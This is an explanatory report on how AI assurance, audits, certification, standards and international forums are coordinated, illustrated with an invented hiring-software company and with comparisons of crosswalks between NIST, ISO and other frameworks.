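# Coordinating AI assurance, audits and standards across governments, companies and civil society

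## What AI assurance, audits and standards are, and why they developed separately

AI assurance is the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether people can trust an AI system, or the organisation that develops it, in specified ways. Governments, developers, standards bodies, consultancies and campaign groups all do some of it, and since about 2018 they have produced many tests, audits, standards and certificates for AI. Most of these were developed separately, so a company that sells one AI product in several places can face a different check in each, from people who use the same words to mean different things. Several groups have since tried to link these efforts, in ways that range from discussion forums to plans for a supervisor of auditors.

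### The basic terms

Assurance is the broadest term. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) uses it for work by the developer, by a company that deploys the system, or by a third-party assessor (a person or body outside the developer).

An evaluation tests what a model or system can do or tends to do. An audit is a structured check of a system or organisation against stated criteria, and it ends in a reported conclusion. Auditors often use evaluations as evidence, but a test score alone is not an audit. An audit also requires someone to decide beforehand what score is good enough and someone to take responsibility for the conclusion.

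A technical standard is a published set of requirements, methods or terms that the members of a standards body have agreed on. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish many AI standards. A standard turns a principle such as fairness into something an auditor can check. The Global Network Initiative's *MAP AI Literature Review* describes this as a "critical mediating role".

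Conformity assessment means showing that a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements. Under ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for the field, an assessment still counts if it shows the requirements are not met. A company can assess itself, a customer can assess a supplier, or an independent body can assess either. Certification is an independent body's written statement that the requirements are met. ISO/IEC defines it as "third-party attestation", and Gaia-X's *Certification*, an entry in a European data project's glossary, uses the same wording. Accreditation is formal recognition that a certifier, laboratory or auditor is competent and impartial, and Gaia-X's *Accreditation* also includes "consistent operation". According to a note in Gaia-X's *Attestation*, neither certification nor accreditation is a legal guarantee.

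### From a written standard to a buyer: one hiring tool

Brackwater, an invented company, sells software that reads job applications and scores the applicants. A supermarket chain is considering buying the software and asks for proof that Brackwater handles AI responsibly.

Brackwater first chooses a written standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for an AI management system. Such a system consists of the policies, responsibilities and controls an organisation uses to run its AI work. Brackwater then hires a certification body, whose auditors read records and interview staff to check whether Brackwater meets the standard. If it does, the certification body issues a certificate.

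The supermarket cannot easily tell whether the certifier is competent, so an accreditor checks the certifier. In Britain this is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). According to its *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*, UKAS applies two further standards, ISO/IEC 17021-1 for all certifiers of management systems and ISO/IEC 42006 for certifiers of AI management systems. UKAS also watches certifiers at work, and during its AI pilot it did so in Britain, the United States, China and India. The pilot's first group had seven certification bodies. The British Standards Institution received the first accreditation, as BSI (2025) announced that November. Individuals can be certified too. PECB (2026) reports that UKAS accredited it in August 2026 to certify people who implement and audit AI systems.

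The supermarket can now trace Brackwater's certificate to a certifier and the certifier to an accreditor. But the auditors looked at how Brackwater manages AI, and nobody in that chain had to test whether the software scores women and men the same way.

That takes a different check, which New York City requires. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the city's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public and candidates have received certain notices. The core calculation compares the groups' selection rates. If Brackwater's tool puts through 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the women's rate is 0.75 of the men's. A common American rule of thumb treats a ratio under 0.8 as a warning sign of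 disparate impact, which means that a practice disadvantages one group, even if nobody intended it to.

The auditor has a good deal of freedom beyond that calculation. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) shows one way to turn the law into audit criteria. Besides the ratio, its criteria cover how the organisation controls the risk of disparate impact and how it decides which harms to deal with first. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law leaves the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors can also construct the test data in several ways, each of which could give a very different outcome, so Brackwater could do well with one honest auditor and badly with another.

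The regulator is the last link in the chain. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reviewed the city department's enforcement of the law and called it "ineffective", citing problems with complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Even a careful audit does little for applicants if the regulator cannot identify employers that have skipped theirs.

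### What each participant brings and wants

Only governments can make a check compulsory. In return they want evidence solid enough to enforce on, ideally without driving business away.

Companies hold the systems and usually pay for the assessment. They want a document that helps them enter markets and satisfies the people who ask for one. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, from the trade association techUK, reports that investors now require assurance evidence in due diligence, that insurers consider it in coverage decisions and that procurement teams are starting to treat AI governance as a contractual duty. Companies also have reasons to disclose as little as possible. Depending on the service, an assessor may need the training data, the algorithm and its parameters, the monitoring arrangements, or only the paperwork. The UK government found that firms withhold information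 because they worry about commercial secrets, put delivery first or do not realise what risks their systems pose. Some don't know what the assessor needs and fear handing over too much.

Assessors supply the expertise. They want access and payment, often from the company they are assessing, which gives them a conflict of interest when they have bad news to report.

Standards bodies supply a slow procedure for getting people who disagree to settle on a text. Revising the ISO/IEC vocabulary, which only defines terms, involved 51 national bodies and seven other organisations in five meetings over three years, with successive drafts and votes, according to BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 17000:2020 Conformity assessment*. Standards bodies want a text that many people will adopt.

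Civil society groups generally have neither legal authority nor access, and contribute scrutiny from outside. For example, the research institute Data & Society submitted its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* when the city was drafting its audit rule. Such groups tend to want results that the public can read and audits that look at the people a system affects.

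### Why the efforts run in parallel

Much of the separation comes from law. New York City requires an outside audit of Brackwater's software. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice of AI use and banned them from using it in a discriminatory way (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). The European Union's AI Act classes hiring tools as high-risk, but the provider assesses its own product. The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out this procedure, with no outside body, for every category on the Act's list of high-risk uses except biometrics. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start of those duties to 2 December 2027, partly because standards were late.

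Some sectors, including machinery and aircraft, also had their own safety regimes, each with its own inspectors and paperwork, long before their products contained AI. The AI Act overlapped with machinery law, so the 2026 regulation moved machinery largely out of the Act and back under machinery law.

People also disagree about what counts as a risk. New York's law is about discrimination in hiring, while a national security agency would want to know whether a model helps someone build a weapon. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), found that approaches to classifying risk "remain uneven" even where international bodies had begun working on common methods.

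Commercial and national interests also discourage coordination. Assessors earn money from their own methods and have little reason to give them away. The stakes are higher between states. Chatham House, a London policy institute, argues that the United States has nothing to gain from binding its AI companies by treaty, since it can pass its own rules if it wants them. It also argues that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. *State of AI Governance, 2025* (Takshashila Institution, 2026) concludes that every major power chose innovation over accountability in 2025. That claim is sweeping, given that the EU kept its AI Act, but the delay to the Act's duties for high-risk systems fits it.

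### Harmful duplication and useful variety

Some of this separation is wasteful. In March 2026, BSI (2026) announced that it held accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from American, British and Dutch national bodies. All three had examined the same certifier's fitness to certify against the same standard. The American accreditation may well reassure American customers, but it probably adds little information to the other two.

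When two checks measure different things, replacing both with one can leave some harms unchecked. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls the New York law's audits "disparate impact audits" instead of "bias audits", the law's own term, because they measure one type of bias and only by race and gender. If every jurisdiction copied that method, Brackwater's tool could mark down older or disabled applicants and still pass every audit.

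The benefit of using different audit methods depends on how independent they are. Suppose each of two methods misses one faulty tool in five. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss a faulty tool only one time in twenty-five. But if both auditors use the same test data, and the fault lies in what the data leaves out, the second audit will miss it too, so the combined miss rate stays at about one in five.

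Different test data can give very different outcomes, so a company that chooses its own method can look for one that gives a favorable result. Three audits are better than one if somebody outside the company sees all three, but they may be worse than one if the company publishes only the most favorable.

The European Union's 2026 regulation adopted a reasonable test for deciding which checks to drop. The Commission may limit an AI Act requirement where product law already gives an equal or higher level of protection, but overlapping paperwork alone would not be enough.

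### How fragmented the field is

The best-known figure on fragmentation is that only seven countries belong to all the major AI governance initiatives. It dates from September 2024 and comes from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of a group of experts serving in a personal capacity. The World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025) still presented it as current in October 2025.

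The group took seven initiatives from outside the UN:

- the OECD's AI principles (2019)
- the G20's AI principles (2019)
- the drafting group for the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023) and the Seoul Ministerial Declaration (2024), both from AI safety summits

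It then counted which states were party to each. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States were party to all seven, and 118 countries were party to none.

Those seven countries are the G7, and because one of the sampled documents was a G7 statement, no other country could have had a full score. The figure of 118 is more informative, since those countries include 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African group and none of the 29 in its Western European and Others group. Even so, the sample left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which has near-universal support. It also counted participation in political texts and talks, so a country could join all seven and still refuse to accept anyone else's audit. The advisory body itself thought selectivity was understandable at an early stage. Since then, the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance has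 met, in Geneva in July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes it as the first international AI forum to seat all 193 member states alongside companies and civil society.

The advisory body's findings on standards matter more for assurance. It counted 117 AI standards from the main international standards bodies by mid-2024, up from 3 in 2018. Those standards bodies had not agreed on definitions of fairness, safety or transparency, and no global mechanism existed to coordinate them.

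Similar problems appear in the wording of international documents. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 documents from January 2018 to August 2025, eight of them from EU bodies and the rest from the OECD, the G20, UNESCO, the UN and the Council of Europe. A legal researcher tagged the concepts in six of the documents by hand and found 75, of which 18 appeared in all six. For the full set, the team used BERTopic, software that groups sentences by meaning, and two members then labelled the groups as topics. The EU texts yielded 100 topics and the others 58. The two sets shared 26, about a fifth of all distinct topics. Combining the hand-tagged and BERTopic results gave 157 concepts.

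The team concluded that international bodies often use the same terms, such as "trustworthy" or "human-centric" AI, for different values, and that this ambiguity undermines mutual recognition. They also reported persistent fragmentation and "siloed activities". The evidence for the point about language is better than the evidence for silos, because comparing texts can show that two institutions stress different things but not whether their staff work together. Some of the differences between the texts must also come from the type of document, since the AI Act and its guidelines have to deal with enforcement and a G20 statement does not. The team left out national policies and technical standards, where auditors find many of their criteria.

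### Five degrees of coordination

Attempts to join up assurance work differ a great deal in what they ask of the participants. They fall into five degrees.

| Degree | What participants do | What they give up |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging information | Tell one another about their rules, tests and incidents | Staff time and some confidentiality |
| Mapping frameworks | Match the requirements of one framework to those of another, in a table known as a crosswalk | Convenient vagueness, because gaps become visible |
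| Sharing methods | Use the same tests or audit criteria | Freedom to design their own checks |
| Recognising each other's results | Accept another party's assessment without repeating it | Their own check before a product enters their market |
| Accepting a common authority | Let one body set the rules or settle disputes | The final decision |

The first two take little effort. Officials in New York and Illinois could share information about complaints over hiring software, or make a table of where their two laws overlap, without either state having to change anything. Two of the proposals from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI also take little effort: a twice-yearly policy dialogue, and a standards exchange that would keep a register of definitions.

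Sharing methods has a drawback that is easy to overlook. If both places adopted the same bias test, Brackwater could compare its results across them, but applicants would lose the protection of a second test that might catch bias the first one missed.

Recognising results is a bigger step still. An Illinois regulator that accepted a New York audit would also accept the auditor's choice of test data, including any mistake in it, and would be accountable to Illinois residents for work it had not done. Accreditation can help by giving the regulator some reason to trust an assessor it does not know.

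Under a common authority, participants follow decisions even when they disagree with them. The EU's AI Act comes closest to this, since it binds member states and companies without further national legislation. But the Act centralizes the rules more than the checking, and it leaves the checking of a hiring tool like Brackwater's to the company that sells it.

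## Discussion forums and the role of civil society

People who assess AI in different countries and organisations can start by exchanging information, without changing any laws or tests. Three forums do this for AI assurance. The Forum for Cooperation on AI serves seven governments, Partnership on AI relies on a working group of 21 specialists, and the UN's Global Dialogue is open to every member state.

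### The Forum for Cooperation on AI

The forum began in 2019 as a joint project of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) in Brussels. According to Brookings, it brings together senior officials from Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States with experts from industry, civil society and academia. Cameron Kerry and Elham Tabassi of Brookings lead it with Andrea Renda of CEPS.

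Brookings discloses that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft give it unrestricted donations, and states that donations do not influence its findings. All four companies sell AI, so these donations are relevant to anyone reading the forum's advice on regulation. Still, an unrestricted gift probably gives a donor less influence over a project than a grant for that project would.

Before a dialogue, the organisers send participants a briefing with discussion questions. The talks follow the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The organisers can then publish a summary without names. Sometimes the scholars who run the forum also write a report with recommendations based on the discussions. These recommendations are the scholars' own and do not bind the officials who attended.

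Participants in the July 2026 dialogue generally agreed that the world needs independent evaluators beyond the government institutes that test AI, and more data on how systems behave in real use. Several wanted assessment to continue after release, because models change. They also complained that outsiders see little of how the leading developers control risks internally, and suggested separating what companies should tell the public from what they should tell evaluators, a useful distinction for anyone designing an audit. But because the summary is anonymous, readers cannot tell whether the agreement included officials who could pay for independent evaluation or only experts who would like to do it.

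The forum's main recommendations date from October 2021. Brookings' *Strengthening international cooperation on AI* has 15 of them, and several bear on assurance:

- agree on a common definition of AI and the outlines of a risk-based approach
- cooperate on accountability, possibly including standards for auditing AI systems
- set up a database of AI standards under development
- extend trade rules on international standards from goods to services, where most AI standards will apply
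- fund wider participation in standards bodies

Trade is one argument for common audit standards. If countries audit AI in compatible ways, developers face fewer barriers abroad and auditors can compete across borders, which might improve quality and lower prices. But shared criteria alone would not establish whether a foreign auditor can be trusted.

In its history of the forum, Brookings names no government that acted on the recommendations, though it quotes Nadine Dorries, then the UK's digital secretary, who called the report "excellent" and a "helpful step". Some of the ideas did appear later. At the UN in July 2026, for example, a speaker from the IT company Infosys mentioned an AI standards exchange database as a possible starting point for connecting rules. That resembles the 2021 proposal, but other people could easily have had the same idea.

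Any influence the forum has may come more from its timing. Brookings' list of past dialogues shows that participants discussed conformity assessment under the EU's draft AI Act in October 2022, more than a year before the Act became law. They discussed the national AI safety institutes shortly before the institutes' network first met in San Francisco, and in May 2025 they discussed the G7's reporting framework for AI companies. Officials who attended had a chance to hear objections from other governments while they could still act on them. The list gives only topics, so it doesn't show whether they changed anything as a result.

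### Partnership on AI's assurance programme

Partnership on AI (PAI) is a non-profit that several large technology companies founded in 2016. Its assurance programme is meant to produce a roadmap for policymakers. According to PAI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem*, staff held consultations online and in person through 2025, with guidance from a policy steering committee and a working group.

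The working group has 21 members. Six work for Intuit, Microsoft, Mastercard or Adobe, and others work for firms that sell assurance or governance services, such as Credo AI and Eticas. Civil society members include the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla. The only two government officials are British. Kerry and Tabassi, from the Forum for Cooperation on AI, are also members.

Such a group knows how assurance works in practice, but it has a stake in the answers to the programme's questions. One question for 2026 is what creates demand for external assurance, and several members earn their living from that demand. PAI does not name a funder on the programme's page.

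The other questions for 2026 are what a working assurance system needs, which countries it leaves out, why anyone should trust the assessors, and how to keep AI systems accountable after release. PAI published two papers on these subjects in February 2026. At a launch session, PAI's head, Rebecca Finlay, said the message of one paper is that a country with an industrial strategy for AI also needs an assurance strategy (transcript in Digital Watch's *Ensuring Safe AI*, 2026). The other paper covers the gap between richer countries and the Global South and draws on interviews with international assurance and safety experts.

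A recommendation from PAI appears to have come closer to adoption than those of the Forum for Cooperation on AI, though it concerned a related subject. In 2025 PAI called on the leading AI companies to share data on how people use their models. In February 2026 the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, a set of voluntary pledges, included one on usage data. Finlay said that PAI had made "exactly this recommendation". PAI may have influenced the pledge, but the timing alone does not show that it did.

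### Assurance for AI agents at the Delhi summit

PAI launched the papers on 20 February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit, in a session on AI agents. An agent is a system that pursues a goal through several steps on a user's behalf. Owen Larter of Google DeepMind gave the example of telling an agent to get a suit dry-cleaned by Friday and leaving it to find a cleaner, check the price and arrange collection.

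Josephine Teo, the Singaporean minister responsible for digital policy, said that assurance for agents needs testing, standards and independent assessors, and that all of these need more work. Testers ordinarily check a system's output, but with an agent they also have to check the steps it took, since it may reach the right result after doing something its user would never have allowed. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, thought that agents make monitoring after release more important, because they chain actions and adapt over time.

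The speakers named several gaps between countries. Stephanie Ifayemi of PAI put the number of languages in India at over 120 and in Africa at 1,500 to 3,000, far more than current evaluations cover. Priorities also differ, and a Pacific island state may care more about an AI system's environmental effects than the United States does. The cost of computing is another barrier, and Ifayemi cited a figure of 19,500 hours of processor time for HELM, a set of evaluations from Stanford University. Vukosi Marivate, an AI researcher at the University of Pretoria, added that governments need staff who can monitor systems and apply labour and data laws to them. He feared that without such staff, countries would end up with automated decisions that do not reflect their people's values.

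The panellists came closest to disagreeing over Singapore's aim that a company should be able to "test once and comply globally". Marivate accepted that some high-level safety tests could work everywhere but doubted that one test could cover what individual users experience. He said staff at his start-up look at each client's data, uses and operational needs. Both positions can be right for different kinds of test. A test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks may work in many countries, while a test of whether a health chatbot gives safe answers in isiZulu has to be done in isiZulu.

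A less obvious difference was over what "access" meant. When the moderator asked Larter for one commitment on assurance that leading AI companies should make, Larter talked mainly about access to the technology, meaning models that work in more languages and cost less to run. Assessors usually mean permission to examine a company's models. Larter mentioned that only briefly, calling it "not an easy question" because of security. Ifayemi replied, half joking, that PAI could now hold him to account on access, but the two may have been thinking of different commitments.

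Most of the next steps were hopes. For the following 12 months, Ifayemi wanted better incentives for assurance, such as insurance, and accreditation for assessors. She also wanted a tiered approach in which the depth of checking depends on the stakes, whether an agent's actions can be reversed and how much freedom the agent has. An agent that drafts emails would then need less scrutiny than one that moves money. Teo said Singapore would keep revising its guidance for companies that use agents and was testing agents in government with Google. In July, PAI followed up with the Global AI Progress Hub, a public website where organisations can report their progress on responsible AI against a common framework.

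### The UN Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly established the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus on 26 August 2025. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* quotes its mandate to discuss international cooperation, "share best practices and lessons learned" and hold open discussions on AI governance. The quoted mandate does not give the Dialogue power to set rules.

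The first meeting took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 member states could attend, and 163 sent delegations, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The Brookings account of a meeting of all 193 therefore overstates attendance. Companies, academics, technical experts and civil society groups could take part if they registered, as Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* explains. States and other participants had to sign up beforehand to speak in the thematic discussions, according to the United Nations. Outside organisations could also apply to co-chair a discussion, and PAI's Finlay did so for the one on safe AI and how national approaches fit together.

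The most direct proposals on assurance came in that discussion, recorded in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. Finlay's co-chair, Paula Bogantes Zamora of Costa Rica, said the world did not need more AI principles but "a common way to prove they're being implemented". She proposed that, before the 2027 meeting, countries work on shared terms, comparable risk classes, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and multilingual evaluation methods, and start building towards mutual recognition of testing, auditing and certification. Finlay called for companies to disclose more and for a "coherent international assurance ecosystem" to make sense of the disclosures. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, suggested linking countries' regulatory sandboxes, which test products under a regulator's supervision, so that countries could run joint trials and share the evidence.

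These were proposals by individual speakers. The meeting's main product was an 18-page summary that the Dialogue's two overall co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, released in September. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where the co-chairs saw convergence: AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. The last area is the closest to assurance, but its call for "inclusive and interoperable approaches" falls far short of Costa Rica's list.

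Part of the explanation is that the participants wanted different things. Brookings reports that during the consultations beforehand, governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a legal analysis of the statements made in Geneva, finds no mention of human rights in those of Japan, Türkiye or the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to rest on human rights law. These differences affect what auditors check for. An auditor who works from human rights law will look for discrimination and a right of appeal, while one who works from a development agenda might ask whether the system is available and affordable.

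The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that the Dialogue's inclusiveness gives it legitimacy but also makes agreement harder. By contrast, the members of the seven-government forum already agree on a good deal, but they can hardly speak for other countries.

### What civil society contributes

Civil society means organisations outside government and business, from think tanks to campaign groups. Their role in assurance has three parts.

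Some civil society organizations bring the parties together. Brookings, CEPS and PAI can invite a minister, a company and a critic to the same meeting, which a regulator in a dispute with the company might find awkward. Others independently assess AI systems or the rules for them. *Null Compliance*, for example, examined New York's hiring audits. Still others represent people who are affected by AI systems but take no part in the negotiations, and who may never learn that a system made a decision about them.

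Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), which five coalitions wrote after the Geneva meeting, illustrates how representation adds demands that a developer writing its own test has little reason to think of. The coalitions want common benchmarks based on human rights law to replace measures chosen by vendors. For AI in medicine, courts and welfare, they want mandatory minimum performance for each demographic group. A system that is right 95% of the time overall could fail that requirement if it is right only 70% of the time for one group. They also ask for social audits and assessments where people use the system. Some of these demands would be expensive, and the coalitions leave open who would pay.

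The convening role can conflict with the other two. A convener needs companies to keep coming and often needs their money, but an assessor has to be willing to publish a result that a company hates.

### Funding cuts and empty seats

A common worry is that funding cuts and absence from meetings have greatly weakened civil society's role in AI governance. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) addresses the subject in a five-element roadmap for civil society groups, covering participation, resources, agenda setting, the political environment and assurance.

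They compare four earlier attempts to make rules or technologies work together: a project to standardise nanomaterials, the EU's INSPIRE directive on environmental data, telecommunications since the telegraph, and the basic protocols of the internet and web. For each case, they describe the history, the political and commercial climate, the points where somebody intervened and what happened next. They draw four lessons, including the value of early definitions and of ways to verify claims, and apply them to standards bodies, governments, companies and civil society.

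Case histories like these can suggest what outside groups need to have influence, but they are weak evidence on whether AI groups have recently lost funding or seats. Settling that would require comparing the groups' budgets over several years and checking the attendance lists of the relevant bodies.

Google.org, Google's charitable arm, paid for the report. One of the four authors works for Armilla AI, a company with an interest in AI assurance, and the ten-person advisory group includes two Microsoft employees and nobody from a campaign group. The report declares no conflicts of interest. These ties suggest how heavily research on coordination depends on companies that coordination would affect, though they don't make the report's history wrong.

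Attendance in Geneva counts against the strongest version of the worry. More than 1,000 organisations from outside government took part, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, though that figure includes companies, universities and international organisations. The five coalitions complained that, once there, they had few opportunities to talk to governments directly, and that women and Indigenous peoples had too little representation. They asked the UN to help people from the Global South get visas, to confirm speakers properly and to announce changes to panels at least two weeks ahead. The last two requests matter because a group that has spent its travel budget on a three-minute slot loses a lot if the slot is cancelled.

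Standards bodies pose a harder problem, since the work takes years. In 2021, the Forum for Cooperation on AI recommended funding for academics and industry to participate, but did not mention civil society. "Hollowed out" seems too strong for groups that can still attend and write detailed proposals together. The complaint about seats has good support if it means seats with a real chance to speak. The complaint about cuts may well be true, but attendance figures are not a way to test it, because a group can send someone to Geneva and still have lost half its staff.

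### When outsiders cannot read the rules

Civil society groups can do little about a process whose rules are secret. In September 2026, 28 American groups wrote to President Trump about the government's new, unpublished framework for reviewing advanced AI models. The framework implements a June 2026 executive order under which developers can voluntarily give the government early access to their models.

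Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the letter's lead signatory, and its partners asked for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details, but accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some portions. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the free-market right.

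They argued that the public cannot hold the government to account for a review it knows nothing about. They also argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage and help the large companies shape the rules. They added that Congress, which was working on AI legislation, needed to see the framework.

The secrecy affects all of civil society's work. An independent assessor cannot judge whether the review covers the right dangers or how much a pass means. A group that represents disabled people or tenants cannot point out that the review omits harms to them, because it does not know what the review covers. Even a convener would struggle to hold a useful meeting, since only the companies in the room would know the text.

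The order itself suggests that the government's reason for secrecy is national security. According to Brookings, it classifies the process for deciding which models it covers and gives the National Security Agency a leading role. National security would justify secrecy about a particular model's ability to do things like break into computer networks, and perhaps about the exact tests, since a developer could otherwise train its model to pass them. It is a weaker reason for hiding who conducts the review, which kinds of risk they consider and what happens when a model does badly. Restaurant hygiene rules, for example, are public even though inspections are unannounced.

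### Whether forums produce only talk

The obvious objection to all these forums is that people talk and nothing happens, and there is plenty of evidence for it. In seven years, the Forum for Cooperation on AI has produced no clear case of a government adopting one of its recommendations. The Delhi panel ended mostly with hopes, and the Geneva summary reduced concrete proposals on auditing to general support for cooperation. Some participants have lost patience. Finlay (2026) wrote in Fortune in September that the roadmap for dealing with AI risks was already in our hands. The full title of her article, which begins *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, ends with a promise to say what needs to happen now.

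Defenders reply that agreements need shared vocabulary and personal contacts first. The evidence for contacts is fairly good, since the same few people keep appearing. Kerry and Tabassi help run one forum and advise PAI, two British officials sit with them in PAI's working group, and PAI's head co-chaired the UN discussion. When those officials later need to know how another country audits AI, they will know whom to call. But a small circle can mistake its own agreement for everyone's. There are also signs that shared definitions can come before shared rules. Participants in the July dialogue reported that New York and California had coordinated on what counts as an AI incident, which is necessary for comparing the two states' incident reports.

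The case for a shared vocabulary is weaker than it looks, because rulebooks can use the same word for different requirements. At the UN, Syed Ahmed of Infosys described his company's attempt to use AI to match requirements across rulebooks. He said that "transparency", which appeared to mean roughly the same thing everywhere, meant in an ISO standard that a model should be explainable, but in the EU's AI Act it meant keeping logs and other evidence. Ahmed concluded that a shared list of terms would not be enough and that someone had to match the individual controls.

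Defenders of these forums are probably right that talk helps, but that does not justify any amount of it. A forum deserves more credit when its members name a product and a date. Costa Rica did so in Geneva, and its list of shared terms, risk classes and reporting formats makes it possible to check progress at the next Global Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

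## How frameworks are mapped and company reports made comparable

In Geneva, Syed Ahmed called for AI frameworks to be matched with one another. Government agencies, standards bodies and companies already do this for at least some pairs of frameworks, and publish the results as crosswalks. Company reports are also hard to compare, because two developers can use the same words for quite different practices.

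### Making a crosswalk

Many AI crosswalks compare another framework with the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency. Organisations follow it voluntarily. It sorts their work into four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities, Map covers a system's purpose and context, Measure covers testing, and Manage covers what the organisation does about the risks.

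Creating a crosswalk between two frameworks starts with splitting each into separate requirements. Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA) did this to compare its guidebook for developers with NIST's framework. TTA (2024) lists 72 subcategories from NIST's framework and 67 questions from the Korean guidebook.

For each requirement, they then look for anything in the other framework that serves the same purpose. There may be several candidates. For example, the Korean question about whether a company has identified its system's risk factors has five candidates among the NIST subcategories.

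Finally, they should mark each match as full, partial or absent. The Korean table does most of this. The entry for a NIST subcategory with no Korean counterpart is "No equivalent item", and an asterisk marks Korean questions that cover only part of a broader American requirement. For example, one question in the Korean guidebook is whether a company has a process for notifying people of ethical problems such as discrimination. The matching NIST subcategory covers regularly building outside feedback into a system's design. An organisation that does the broader task has probably done the narrower one, but not the other way round, so the association links the two in only one direction.

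The number of gaps also depends on which framework is mapped onto the other. Four of the 67 Korean questions have no NIST counterpart, including one about bias from the user interface. In NIST's Govern function alone, 4 of the 19 subcategories have no Korean equivalent. A developer that has worked through the Korean guidebook therefore has more left to do for NIST than one would expect from the four unmatched Korean questions.

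Microsoft supplied the crosswalk between NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard on Brackwater's certificate. The crosswalk does not grade its matches. For example, it pairs NIST's Govern 2.2, which says that "personnel and partners receive AI risk management training", with clause 7.2, "Competence". If an American customer asked Brackwater about NIST's framework, the company could start with the training records it had collected for its certificate. But the table does not show whether clause 7.2 covers partners as well as staff, so Brackwater would have to read both texts.

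The lack of grades matters more for Govern 1.7, which is about retiring AI systems safely. The Korean table lists it as a gap. NIST's published copy of the Microsoft table matches it to a clause called "AI system operation and monitoring", and presents this match the same way as the much closer one on training. Shutting a system down could count as operating it, but a company could monitor a hiring tool for years without deciding what happens to applicants' data when it stops using the tool.

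Two crosswalks with Singapore's AI Verify differ in how finely they divide the requirements. AI Verify is a testing framework with a software toolkit, from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), that helps companies show how their AI systems behave. IMDA and NIST made the first crosswalk together. It matches the whole of Govern 4, which covers an organisation's attitude to risk, to broad ranges such as "Fairness 7.1 - 7.9" (NIST, 2023), so a company would learn roughly where to look but not which check to run.

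The later crosswalk covers NIST's profile for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. It links individual suggested actions to individual AI Verify items (NIST, 2025), which makes it far more useful than the earlier one. But 13 of the actions are linked to the same item, Accountability 9.1.1. A company that has met this item could have taken any number of those actions, and someone who sees only that the item was met cannot tell which.

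### Keeping the table current

A crosswalk goes out of date when either framework changes. In January 2023, NIST mapped its framework to a late draft of ISO/IEC 23894, a standard on AI risk management. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* now marks that table as superseded and lists a revised one from August 2025. The table for ISO/IEC 42001 still refers to the final draft of the standard and has small errors. For example, clause B.2.2 is labeled "AI policy" in one row and "Customers" in another, so a company that relied on the second label could collect the wrong documents.

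Users of NIST's framework submit most of these tables. NIST checks that each submission reflects the NIST framework accurately, uses a resource that is free online and is not an advertisement. These conditions do not require submitters to update their tables. NIST says that listing a table is not an endorsement and does not imply that either framework fully covers the other.

### Fifteen tables or six

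Mapping every framework directly to every other takes much more work as the number of frameworks grows. Suppose a company has to deal with six frameworks. Each one pairs with five others, and each pair needs one crosswalk table, so the company needs 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 tables. If it matches each framework to one common reference instead, it needs only six. For 20 frameworks, it would need 190 tables to map every pair, or 20 with a common reference.

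A common reference also makes updates easier. When one of the six frameworks changes, its owner has to revise one table instead of five. But if the reference changes, all six tables have to be checked.

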